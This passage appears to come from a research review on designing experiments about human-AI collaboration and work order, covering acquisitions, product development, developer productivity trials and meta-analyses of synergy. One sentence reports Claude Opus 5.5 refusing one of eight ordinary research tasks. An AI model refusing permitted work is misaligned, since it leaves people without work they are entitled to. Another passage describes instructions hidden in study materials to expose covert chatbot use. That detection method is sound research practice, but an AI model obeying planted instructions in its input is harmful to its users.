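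The last column reverses the order of the investor and the managers. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's money. Anyone who put both in their top five scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed either could not exceed 66%, so the column mostly measures whether a forecaster picked both. One very good or very bad acquisition can likewise outweigh a dozen ordinary ones, so a study should state in advance whether it will reward ranking deals well overall or avoiding a disaster.

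The tournament did not test people who consult an AI while they think. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested this with 348 people who judged which of two start-ups would do better, with or without a language model and with or without a time limit. The AI and the time limit each changed how people thought about the start-ups, and the AI made them feel more overloaded with information. Neither significantly changed the accuracy of their forecasts.

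This result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. If each participant made one choice and about 60% were right, the standard error for the effect of AI is about 5 percentage points, so the study would reliably detect only an effect of about 15 points or more. The interaction between AI and the time limit would have to be about 29 points or more to be reliably detected.

Evidence from work on real companies is scarcer. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) compares how financial analysts' reports associated with the data platform FactSet changed with how reports that relied on other platforms changed. It assumes that both groups of reports would have followed parallel trends without the AI, and it examines access to AI rather than the order in which people and AI do the work. No randomised trial of human-AI collaboration on live acquisitions appears to have been published.

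### Deals the AI may already know

Researchers can't test a current language model's forecasts simply by giving it famous past takeovers. Its training data may include news of how each deal turned out, so it may be recalling the outcome rather than predicting it, a problem called *leakage*. Removing the companies' names doesn't reliably prevent this, because the industry, price and year can identify a large deal. Even when the model doesn't identify the deal, its training data may cover later events that affected the outcome. For example, a model trained on text from 2025 has information about the pandemic that followed any airline merger of 2019.

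Leakage can also distort a comparison of whether the human or the AI should work first. An AI that has memorised a deal's outcome will appear to perform well in either order, but best when it makes the final judgement, which biases the comparison towards having the human work first.

The Kickstarter tournament is a good model for preventing this. All 30 projects began after the models' training data ended, and Csaszar and colleagues publicly deposited the predictions before anyone knew the results. To guard against people secretly using AI, they hid instructions in the managers' materials that would make a chatbot use telltale words, and they had the three investors work from printed pages on camera.

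Researchers could ask the AI to name the companies in each disguised file and discard any file whose companies it identifies. They should also discard files that analysts recognise. Researchers could then run the AI on similar deals from before and after its training data ends. If it is much more accurate on the older deals, leakage from the training data is a likely reason.

### A trial that is feasible now

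A trial could use disguised files on acquisitions announced after the AI's training data ends, with web search switched off. Each file would contain what the buyer could have known before announcing the deal. Because returns are so noisy, the main outcome should be something graders can check. Researchers could plant four faults in each file, such as revenue counted twice or a contract the largest customer can cancel if the company changes hands, and count how many the final report identifies.

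Researchers would randomly assign analysts to one of two orders. In the human-first order, the analyst would write an assessment and the AI would turn it into the final report. In the AI-first order, the AI would write the assessment and the analyst would finish the report. A third group of analysts would work alone, and the AI would also process every file alone. Combining these analysts' answers with the AI's gives the parallel arrangement. The simplest way to combine them is to report any fault that either found. This rule will catch the most faults but also raise the most false alarms, so the score has to count both faults caught and false alarms.

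A trial of manageable size could detect a rise in the share of planted faults that analysts catch, from 50% in one order to 60% in the other. It would need about 385 faults in each order if every fault counted as independent. If each analyst reviews six files containing 24 faults in total, and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 2.15 and the trial needs about 830 faults, or 35 analysts, in each order. It should use several dozen different files, so that the result doesn't depend on the same six.

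Researchers could give half of the analysts in each order one hour per file and the other half three hours. This would not weaken the test of order, but the trial could detect whether time changes the effect of order only if that effect differed by about 20 points between the two time limits. To test whether experts gain more from going first, researchers would also need each analyst's record on earlier files with planted faults.

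Everyone, including the AI, would submit the report on the same form, which makes it harder for graders to guess who wrote it. The form should include a valuation with a range. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), language models' forecasts of share returns extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic and had ranges that were too narrow. As secondary outcomes, researchers could compare the valuations with abnormal returns immediately and with operating results a few years later.

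To learn how a real board would use the reports, which planted faults can't show, a company could set up a *shadow committee*. This second group would use an AI to assess each live deal while the real committee works as usual. It would receive the same papers on the same day and record its recommendation before the real committee decides. Like a silent trial in a hospital, this shows where the two committees disagree without affecting the decision. If the company turns a target down and another buyer acquires it, the researchers can still follow what happens, though a different owner may get different results.

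The company would have to decide in advance what happens if the shadow committee finds something serious, such as signs of fraud. Directors could hardly justify staying ignorant of it for the sake of a study. A reasonable rule is to pass on any finding above an agreed level of severity immediately and record that the deal was no longer a silent comparison. The shadow committee's members would also hold confidential information that could move share prices, so they would have to follow the same trading restrictions as the real committee. The AI would have to run where the data cannot leave the company.

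One company might complete two or three such deals a year. Even twenty companies pooling their records would take decades to reach 900 deals in each arm, so a shadow committee cannot realistically show whether AI raises returns. But within a year or two it could show how often and at which stage the AI changes a recommendation, and whether the real committee missed the faults the AI finds.

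## Product development

Product development involves generating ideas, selecting a few and building them, and the theories apply to different stages. Raisch and Fomina's predictions concern the mix of ideas. Choudhary and colleagues' case for combining separate judgments best fits selection, because the person and the AI can both answer the same question. Building most resembles Sen and Jakkaraju's sequence, because each decision depends on earlier ones. A study that scores only the finished product can't show at which stage the AI helped, or whether a gain at one stage offset a loss at another.

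### Whether AI can replace a teammate

The largest experiment on ideas inside a company took place in 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported on 776 professionals, and the published version in *Organization Science* covers 791. Participants spent a day working online on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research employee, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each person or pair listed five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

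The table gives average quality in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from the second person | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

One person with AI scored 0.13 above a pair without it. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.35, so the person with AI was at worst slightly behind the pair. By average quality, the AI therefore replaced a teammate on this one-day task. It is less clear that AI helps pairs, because their gain of 0.15 could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

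A firm that will launch only its best concepts may still want two people, rather than one, working with AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of those from individuals with AI and 6% of those from individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

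The experiment had no AI-alone baseline, so it shows augmentation for individuals but can't test synergy. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether they improved the proposal by choosing and steering those sentences well, or whether the AI would have written an equally good one unaided. People in the AI arms also had an hour of training in using the tool on consumer-goods problems, so the gain comes from the AI and the training together.

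The results suggest that job descriptions may not measure expertise well. Working alone without AI, employees who regularly develop products scored no higher than those who rarely do. AI raised the regular developers' scores by 0.43 and the others' by 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Ideas before or after the AI's

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, tested when a team should get access to AI. They gave 148 teams of three students in China the task of combining two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into new products. Every team had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 for a final review. The researchers randomly varied when a team could use a language model, and four raters scored the proposals without knowing which teams had used it. (A fifth group had the AI during the search,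 with a warning not to rely on it too much.)

| AI available | Average rating for creativity | Distinct ideas at the end of the search | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| During the search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Teams that had AI during the search scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it during selection (interval 0.06 to 0.65), although both groups sent it about as many requests. The teams that had AI during selection spent much of their time searching again. They used 29% of their requests to look for new options, compared with 11% in the same 15 minutes for teams that had used the AI from the start.

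Late access resembles human-first work, because the team thinks first and the AI can read the team's chat when it joins. The result is therefore evidence against Sen and Jakkaraju's preferred order, but it is weak evidence because the students were not proven experts and people made the final choice in every arm. The AI also had instructions to produce as many ideas as possible during the search and to refine and evaluate ideas during selection, so the two arms differ in what the AI did as well as when it did it.

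The main score also penalises late teams for submitting more proposals, which the rules encouraged. Teams knew that quantity would count a little, but the score is the average rating of a team's proposals, so a team with one proposal rated 5 falls to 4.5 if it adds another rated 4. If each team's best proposal counts instead, the advantage of early access shrinks from 0.36 to 0.22 points (p = 0.055). That comparison somewhat favours the late teams, since submitting more proposals gave them more chances at a good one. Early access probably does produce better ideas, but by less than 0.36 points.

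*Timing Matters* (2025), an experiment with 60 writers, gives a reason to let people think before they use AI. Writers who used a language model from the start produced ideas more similar to the model's than writers who first thought alone did (0.90 against 0.65 on the study's similarity score). They also wrote fewer ideas, 3.9 against 5.6, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). If many employees stay close to the same AI's suggestions, their ideas should converge, even if each person's list looks varied. In the team experiment, however, proposals from early and late teams were about equally similar to those of other teams.

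The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the writers in both groups had the AI before any selection took place. A firm could have people think alone for five minutes, use the AI for the next ten and only then start choosing. An experiment could compare this with using the AI for all 15 minutes, and should measure variety across teams as well as within them.

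What the AI contributes may matter as much as when it contributes. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which questions from the AI increased the variety of people's ideas. Suggestions from the AI reduced that variety when people listed unusual uses for an object, but not when they invented products. The researchers think people inventing a product treat suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them because they must first identify a real need.

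*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also supports starting from a need. One of the most successful ways to make AI-generated ideas more varied was to have people identify unmet needs and the AI propose solutions. In this human-first sequence, the person gives the AI only a problem, not a draft. Choudhary and colleagues would expect it to work if people have information about customers that the AI lacks. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) likewise relies on people to observe customers closely and warns that firms do little to protect this work.

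### Choosing among cheap ideas

A large pool of ideas is only useful to a team that can recognise the good ones. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best two of 4 ideas average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. A team that ranks ideas perfectly therefore gains almost one standard deviation from the larger pool. If its judgments correlate with true quality at 0.5, it gains half as much, and if it chooses at random, it gains nothing.

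At Procter & Gamble, AI improved participants' ideas but not their ability to pick the best one. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI and 20% for a random pick. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because their ideas were better overall. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have reinforced people's confidence in their early ideas, or that people understand an idea less well if they didn't fully develop it themselves. However, the experiment does not test AI-assisted selection, because participants may not have used the AI when they chose.

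The paper cites a field experiment by Lane and colleagues on early-stage innovations as a sign that AI-generated explanations can suppress evaluators' independent judgment. An experiment could test this by giving some evaluators the AI's score with an explanation, some the score alone and some neither. Half of the evaluators in the first two groups would rate each idea before seeing the AI's output. All three groups should rate the same ideas, and customers should judge every idea, including those the evaluators reject, to avoid selective labels.

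Replacing the evaluators with AI could hide the effects under study. Huang and colleagues had ten language models score the same proposals that the human raters had scored. The models' combined scores correlated with the raters' at 0.61, and the models also rated teams with AI above teams without it. But the models' scores showed no difference between early and late access, while the human ratings differed by 0.59 standard deviations. A firm that relied on these models would conclude that the timing of access didn't matter. Agreement among the human raters was modest, so it is hard to prove which panel was right, which is a reason to ask customers as well.

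### Ratings, purchase intent and sales

Firms want products that people buy and keep using, but a trial may have to settle for something quicker.

| Outcome | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Within days | Experts may disagree, or reward length and good writing |
| Purchase intent | Within days or weeks | People say what they would buy without paying for it |
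| Launch | Usually after months | The firm decides what to launch, and cheaper building can lower its standards |
| Sales or use | Months or years after launch | Price, advertising and competitors also matter, and rejected ideas have no sales |

Researchers measure *purchase intent* by asking potential customers how likely they are to buy a product. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* used a five-point scale on which "definitely would not purchase" counts as 0, "probably would purchase" as 75% and "definitely would purchase" as 100%. It compared 200 ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products to sell to college students for up to $50. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% when it was given only the students' instructions, and 49.3% when it was also given six successful ideas from earlier classes. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

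To test whether GPT-4 scored higher simply because it described its products better, the same researchers had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and asked a new group of customers to rate both versions. The rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points (interval −0.5 to 2.3), so style explains at most a small part of GPT-4's lead of 6 to 9 points. The students had practised pitching, though, so better writing might help people with less training more.

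The rewriting test also gives a rough estimate of how noisy such ratings are. The ratings of the original and rewritten versions correlated at 0.53. If rewriting didn't change an idea's appeal, an idea that scored 20 points above average with one panel of customers would score about 11 points above average with the next. The top-rated idea in a single survey will therefore usually score lower in a second survey, whoever proposed it.

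If judges do reward polish, they can reverse the result of a trial that compares having the person or the AI work first. When the AI works last, its fluent prose stays in the final text, but a person editing after it may make the text rougher. The judges would then rate the human-first proposals higher even if both orders produced the same products. Having one AI rewrite every final proposal in the same style and length would remove most of this bias. This would also help in a trial like Procter & Gamble's, where proposals from individuals averaged 886 words with AI and 381 without it.

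### Developers who won't work without AI

Software is the best-studied area of product development. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial that became widely known because AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

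Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for timing the work.

The trial's best feature was that developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. Studies that count lines of code or completed tasks can show a gain when the AI only writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by measuring the time taken for a fixed piece of work. The slowdown they found is out of date, because newer systems have overtaken the tools they tested.

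METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first one. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). The change from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster among returning developers is larger than chance would usually produce. But METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has changed, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

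Some developers wouldn't join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 25% of her time overall. If she withholds 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the saving on the remaining 70 is only 14%. Randomisation gives a valid estimate for the tasks she submits, but those tasks don't represent all her work.

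The results are also less reliable because some developers refused to do tasks after random assignment. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers tend to abandon their longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without it falls and AI looks less useful than it is. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away. Some developers let an AI agent work on one task while they did another, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

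METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Another option is to assign developers, rather than tasks, to arms with or without AI, but even more people might refuse to take part. A trial that tests whether the human or the AI should work first would avoid much of this problem, because everyone would have AI.

### More code but few more products

Since the first METR trial, developers have moved from tools that suggest the next line to agents that complete whole tasks alone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active user from a year earlier. The comparison is not randomized, but it tracks the same work from the first line of code to the finished release.

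| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (*commits*) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain depends almost entirely on what researchers count. In four large app stores, new apps generally became more common, but their total use did not rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers haven't found them yet.

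Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do, such as checking code and deciding what to release. They estimate that more AI output is a poor substitute for this human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, the output is:

output = [½ × (AI-assisted work)⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

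AI-assisted work and human work both start at 1. If AI-assisted work rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output only to 1.26. A trial that gives developers a better AI but does not change the checking may therefore find little improvement in releases, however good the AI is.

The same problem affects estimates from inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. On GitHub, lines of code grew far faster than releases, so the assumption is hard to accept without checking what the additional code does.

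### Giving everyone the same builder

When people or AI systems choose what to build and then build it, a poor result may come from a bad choice or bad execution. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these two causes. It studies AI research, where a typical task is to train a better model with limited computing power, but its design would also suit product development.

A *Researcher*, which may be a person or an AI system, chooses an experiment, reads the report and decides what to try next. A *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without being told whether the Researcher is human. AI monitors check the messages in both directions. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that only the Coder can see, so a Researcher can't win by exploiting luck in the visible scores.

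Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one chip. The main measure compares how much of it two Researchers need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ AI's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI reaches the expert's final score after 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and had a multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favored the experts because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 of them and used only the best human attempt on each task, but averaged the AI's six attempts. A run cost about $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

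Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the division of work distorted the results. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it both chose and ran the experiments as when it worked through the Coder (the ratio of the two multipliers was 1.05, interval 0.69 to 1.67). When they hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the multipliers of two other Claude models fell to about half or less, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. Product teams rarely know exactly how customers will score their work, so an AI's advantage is likely to be smaller there than on tasks with a clear score.

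In TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the AI earns points by agreeing with them. The researchers themselves agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. An AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, whereas in TasteVal it would get a better result.

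TasteVal has the person-alone and AI-alone baselines that most studies of collaboration lack, but no arm in which people and AI choose experiments together. Adding one could properly test Sen and Jakkaraju's central prediction. An expert would direct the first 20 hours of computing and an AI the last 20, or the other way round, with the same Coder throughout. The researchers would pick the experts by their results on earlier tasks. In the human-first arm, the AI would finish the work, which it did not do in the diagnostic trials.

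There is some reason to expect experts and AI to complement each other. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while the AI system Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An expert could pass that measurement to the AI by going first, or use it to discard the AI's false leads by going second, so either order might well do better in the experiment.

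For product development, the fixed Coder would become an agent that turns any concept into a web page and a working prototype in a standard style. A person, an AI, or both in either order would decide which concept to build next, with a budget of perhaps ten prototypes. After each one, a panel of customers would report their purchase intent. The final score would come from a second panel that neither the person nor the AI had consulted, and ideally also from a few real sales at the planned price.

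## Combining studies as AI systems change

Few trials of human-AI collaboration are large enough to settle a question alone. A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies, which makes the average more precise but mixes different tasks, people and AI systems. The differences between AI systems are the biggest problem because the systems keep improving while researchers collect results.

### What experiments from 2020 to 2023 found

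The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several arrangements, so the meta-analysis includes 370 comparisons.

Percentages of correct answers and ratings of quality can't be averaged directly. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore expressed synergy in standard deviations, using a measure called *Hedges' g* (which also includes a small correction for small samples):

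g ≈ (score together − score of the better partner) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose an AI alone gets 80% of diagnoses right, doctors using it average 76%, and the standard deviation is 16 points. Then g is (76 − 80) ÷ 16, or −0.25. The average g across all 370 comparisons was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
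| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant (p = 0.006).

Much of the split in the last two rows comes from the baseline. When the person is the stronger partner, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, and the two figures differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data. People gained less from the AI in those experiments (0.40) than when the AI was stronger (0.74), but they still achieved synergy because they only had to beat their own score. When the AI was stronger, they had to beat the AI's higher score. The baseline may also explain much of the "dominance trap".

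True effects also vary widely around the average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve with the published variance, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and +1.9, and four in ten are positive. The average is therefore of very little use for predicting the effect at one hospital.

It provides even less evidence about Sen and Jakkaraju's preferred order, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. In one exception, an experiment by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient and the AI then produced the final assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The result is promising for letting the AI make the final assessment, but it comes from a single experiment.

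### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

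| Synergy (g) | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Comparisons where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 |

The overall difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The evidence is stronger for comparisons that included explanations, perhaps because feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly.

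Even so, the re-analysis indicates that the −0.23 applies mostly to people who used an unfamiliar AI for about half an hour and could not find out when it was wrong, so it need not be a lasting limit. If feedback matters, results should also differ between settings, since product teams learn how they did much sooner than boards that approve acquisitions. A trial could test the role of feedback by giving a random half of its participants the right answer after each case and comparing habituation effects between the two groups.

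### Newer experiments with generative AI

There is no good evidence that synergy has become more or less common as AI has improved. In the older data, average synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. But in AutoAnalysis, the October 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 after removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments that scored the AI alone. The gap between −0.35 and the older data's overall average of −0.23 is only about one standard error.

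Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This fits the idea of giving each the work it does better, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

AutoAnalysis can update quickly because AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. However, it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no errors in the extracted numbers.

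### Comparing the effect of order across tasks

A November 2026 experiment seems to support letting the person go first. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two brain teasers that invite a quick wrong answer. One was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show. Participants with AI access could open prepared ChatGPT prompts, whose stored replies were always right.

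| | Correct answers | Prompts opened per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | |
| AI available from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| AI available after an optional first answer | 67% | 1.33 |

Giving people the chance to answer first raised the score by 18 points (p = 0.029). Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest it made people reflect. A simpler explanation is that it made them open the AI's replies twice as often. Compared with people without AI, both AI groups gained about 25 points per reply opened (16 ÷ 0.63 and 34 ÷ 1.33). Anything that makes people consult an AI more will raise their scores if the AI is always right, but the same design might lower them if the AI gets the puzzles wrong.

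The researchers also excluded 20 people after random assignment, 17 of them for inconsistent answers, such as saying they had used ChatGPT when they had not opened a prompt. If each group started with 50 people, all 20 came from the two AI groups, which may no longer be comparable.

To compare this result with others, researchers should calculate the effect of order within each study, so that differences in difficulty cancel out, and then convert it to standard deviations. The figures below are approximate, and the diagnosis figure is derived from the published interval. Positive numbers mean that results were better when the person started.

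| Experiment | Effect of the person starting (95% interval) | What else differed between the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Brain teasers (Hussein Keke and colleagues) | +0.50 (0.05 to 0.94) | How often people consulted the AI |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | −0.31 (−0.78 to 0.18) | Whether physicians automatically saw the two analyses compared |
| Product ideas (Huang and colleagues) | −0.59 (−1.07 to −0.10) | The AI's instructions |

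A simple average would be −0.13, which suggests that order hardly matters, but that figure does not describe any of the three experiments. Researchers could test whether the effect depends on who makes the final decision or how accurate the AI is if they had dozens of studies, but with only three they can do no more than list the differences.

An effect measured in standard deviations also depends on how many cases each person judges. Suppose going first adds 5 percentage points, average accuracy is about 70%, and people's true skill has a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person judges ten cases, chance widens the standard deviation of their scores to about 15 points, and g is 0.33. If each judges 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 7 points and g is 0.74. The longer test makes the same benefit look more than twice as large, so a comparison should show the effect in points as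 well.

### Why a result can expire

The first draft of the 2024 meta-analysis reported experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, and the two together outperformed either alone. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that by May 2023 a referee suspected that GPT-4 had already reversed this result, because it could code faster and better than many people. The researchers dropped the experiments from the paper.

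Published evidence still lags behind current AI models. Everett and colleagues' trial of order and the second Penda trial, both published in 2026, used models of the GPT-4 generation. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each study was typically 281 days old at publication, and 395 days old in journal articles. In 35 of the studies, at least one model already had a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

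A stronger AI raises the AI-alone baseline, often by more than it raises the scores of people using it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. The scores below for people working with a model are approximate, because they add the estimated gain to the average score for people alone.

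| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 39% | 71% |
| People alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Estimated gain from AI | 16 points | 24 points |
| Approximate score together | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Lead over the better partner | 16 points | 8.5 points |

GPT-4o outscored Llama by 32 points when each worked alone but by only about 8 points when each worked with people, and the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The team's lead over its better member, human or AI, was almost 50% smaller with GPT-4o than with Llama. If team scores kept rising in a straight line with the AI's solo score, an AI that scored about 82% alone would match its team, and a more accurate one would do better without people. Two models aren't enough to establish a straight line, but they show how synergy could disappear even if people and AI collaborated as well as before.

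The effect of AI errors also depends on the kind of collaboration. When people could converse with the AI, they improved even on questions it could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann also re-analysed an older set of experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The effect of one-way advice therefore depends heavily on how often the AI errs, which changes with each new model.

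A stronger AI also changes who should correct whom. Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of yes-or-no cases, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% | 27% |
| 95% | 41% | 7% |

A doctor who keeps their own diagnosis in half of all disagreements with the AI does no harm when working with the weakest AI but a lot of harm with the strongest. An experiment that correctly found this approach useful in 2023 could therefore be a poor guide to working with a newer system.

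The person may still be worth having for the remaining 7%. The same referee argued that people supervise accurate systems mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which can't be seen in average accuracy. A hospital should count missed emergencies separately from harmless mistakes, because results about one may become outdated sooner than results about the other.

### Making results last longer

Researchers should record the exact version of the AI, the dates they used it, its instructions and its settings. Only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's sample identified the exact version. Researchers should also state which people, tasks and AI systems their findings are meant to cover, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. They should keep the AI's answers too, since the vendor may withdraw the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility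 Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers published after the model they used had been withdrawn.

When a new model appears, researchers can run it alone on the stored cases without recruiting anyone. Of the ten case files, the old AI solved eight alone. A doctor who worked with it and always knew which answer to trust would have solved nine, because case 6 was the only one the doctor got right and the AI got wrong. Suppose a new AI solves case 6 as well as the original eight. It now scores nine alone, so choosing between its answers and the doctor's can no longer produce synergy. The pair could do better than the AI alone only by working out a correct answer to case 10 that neither had reached separately.

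The rerun can't show how people would respond to the new AI, and the score means little if the stored cases were in its training data. To learn how people respond, researchers could randomly assign doctors to AI systems that are right on 60%, 80% or 95% of the cases, and have half of each group answer before seeing the AI's answer. They could then plot how the effect of order changes with accuracy, and a hospital could use the curve to estimate the effect for a new model from its accuracy. Real models of different strengths would work better than simulated ones because their mistakes are natural.

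Predictions should also refer to relative accuracy instead of a specific product. For example, "Physicians should answer before GPT-4" could be restated as "Physicians who are at least as accurate as the AI on similar past cases should answer first." The restated prediction still applies to GPT-4's successors, although someone has to measure both accuracies again. Predictions should specify how much the physician's and the AI's errors overlap, too, because two AI systems that are both right 80% of the time can require a physician to catch very different mistakes.

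Some findings will outlast the model they were tested on. Iacono expects claims about what AI can do to become outdated fastest, and findings about trust or workflow to last longer. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) likewise distinguishes the software, which changes quickly, from the functions it serves, such as giving feedback. But how long a finding about workflow lasts depends on its cause. Suppose physicians do better when they consult the AI first. The result may hold for several generations of models if the reason is that physicians have more time to check the AI's answer, but it depends on the model if the reason is that the AI knows more.

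### A checklist for a new study

The questions below are for a study testing Sen and Jakkaraju's prediction that an expert followed by an AI does better than an AI followed by an expert. The first three questions need different answers for other predictions.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the study compare the two orders, rather than AI with no AI? | It misses the theory. |
| Does whoever goes second finish the work? | It tests a different sequence. |
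| Did researchers identify the experts from earlier, separate cases? | It can't show what is best for experts. |
| Did the researchers assign the order at random and keep everything else the same? | Something other than order may explain the result. |
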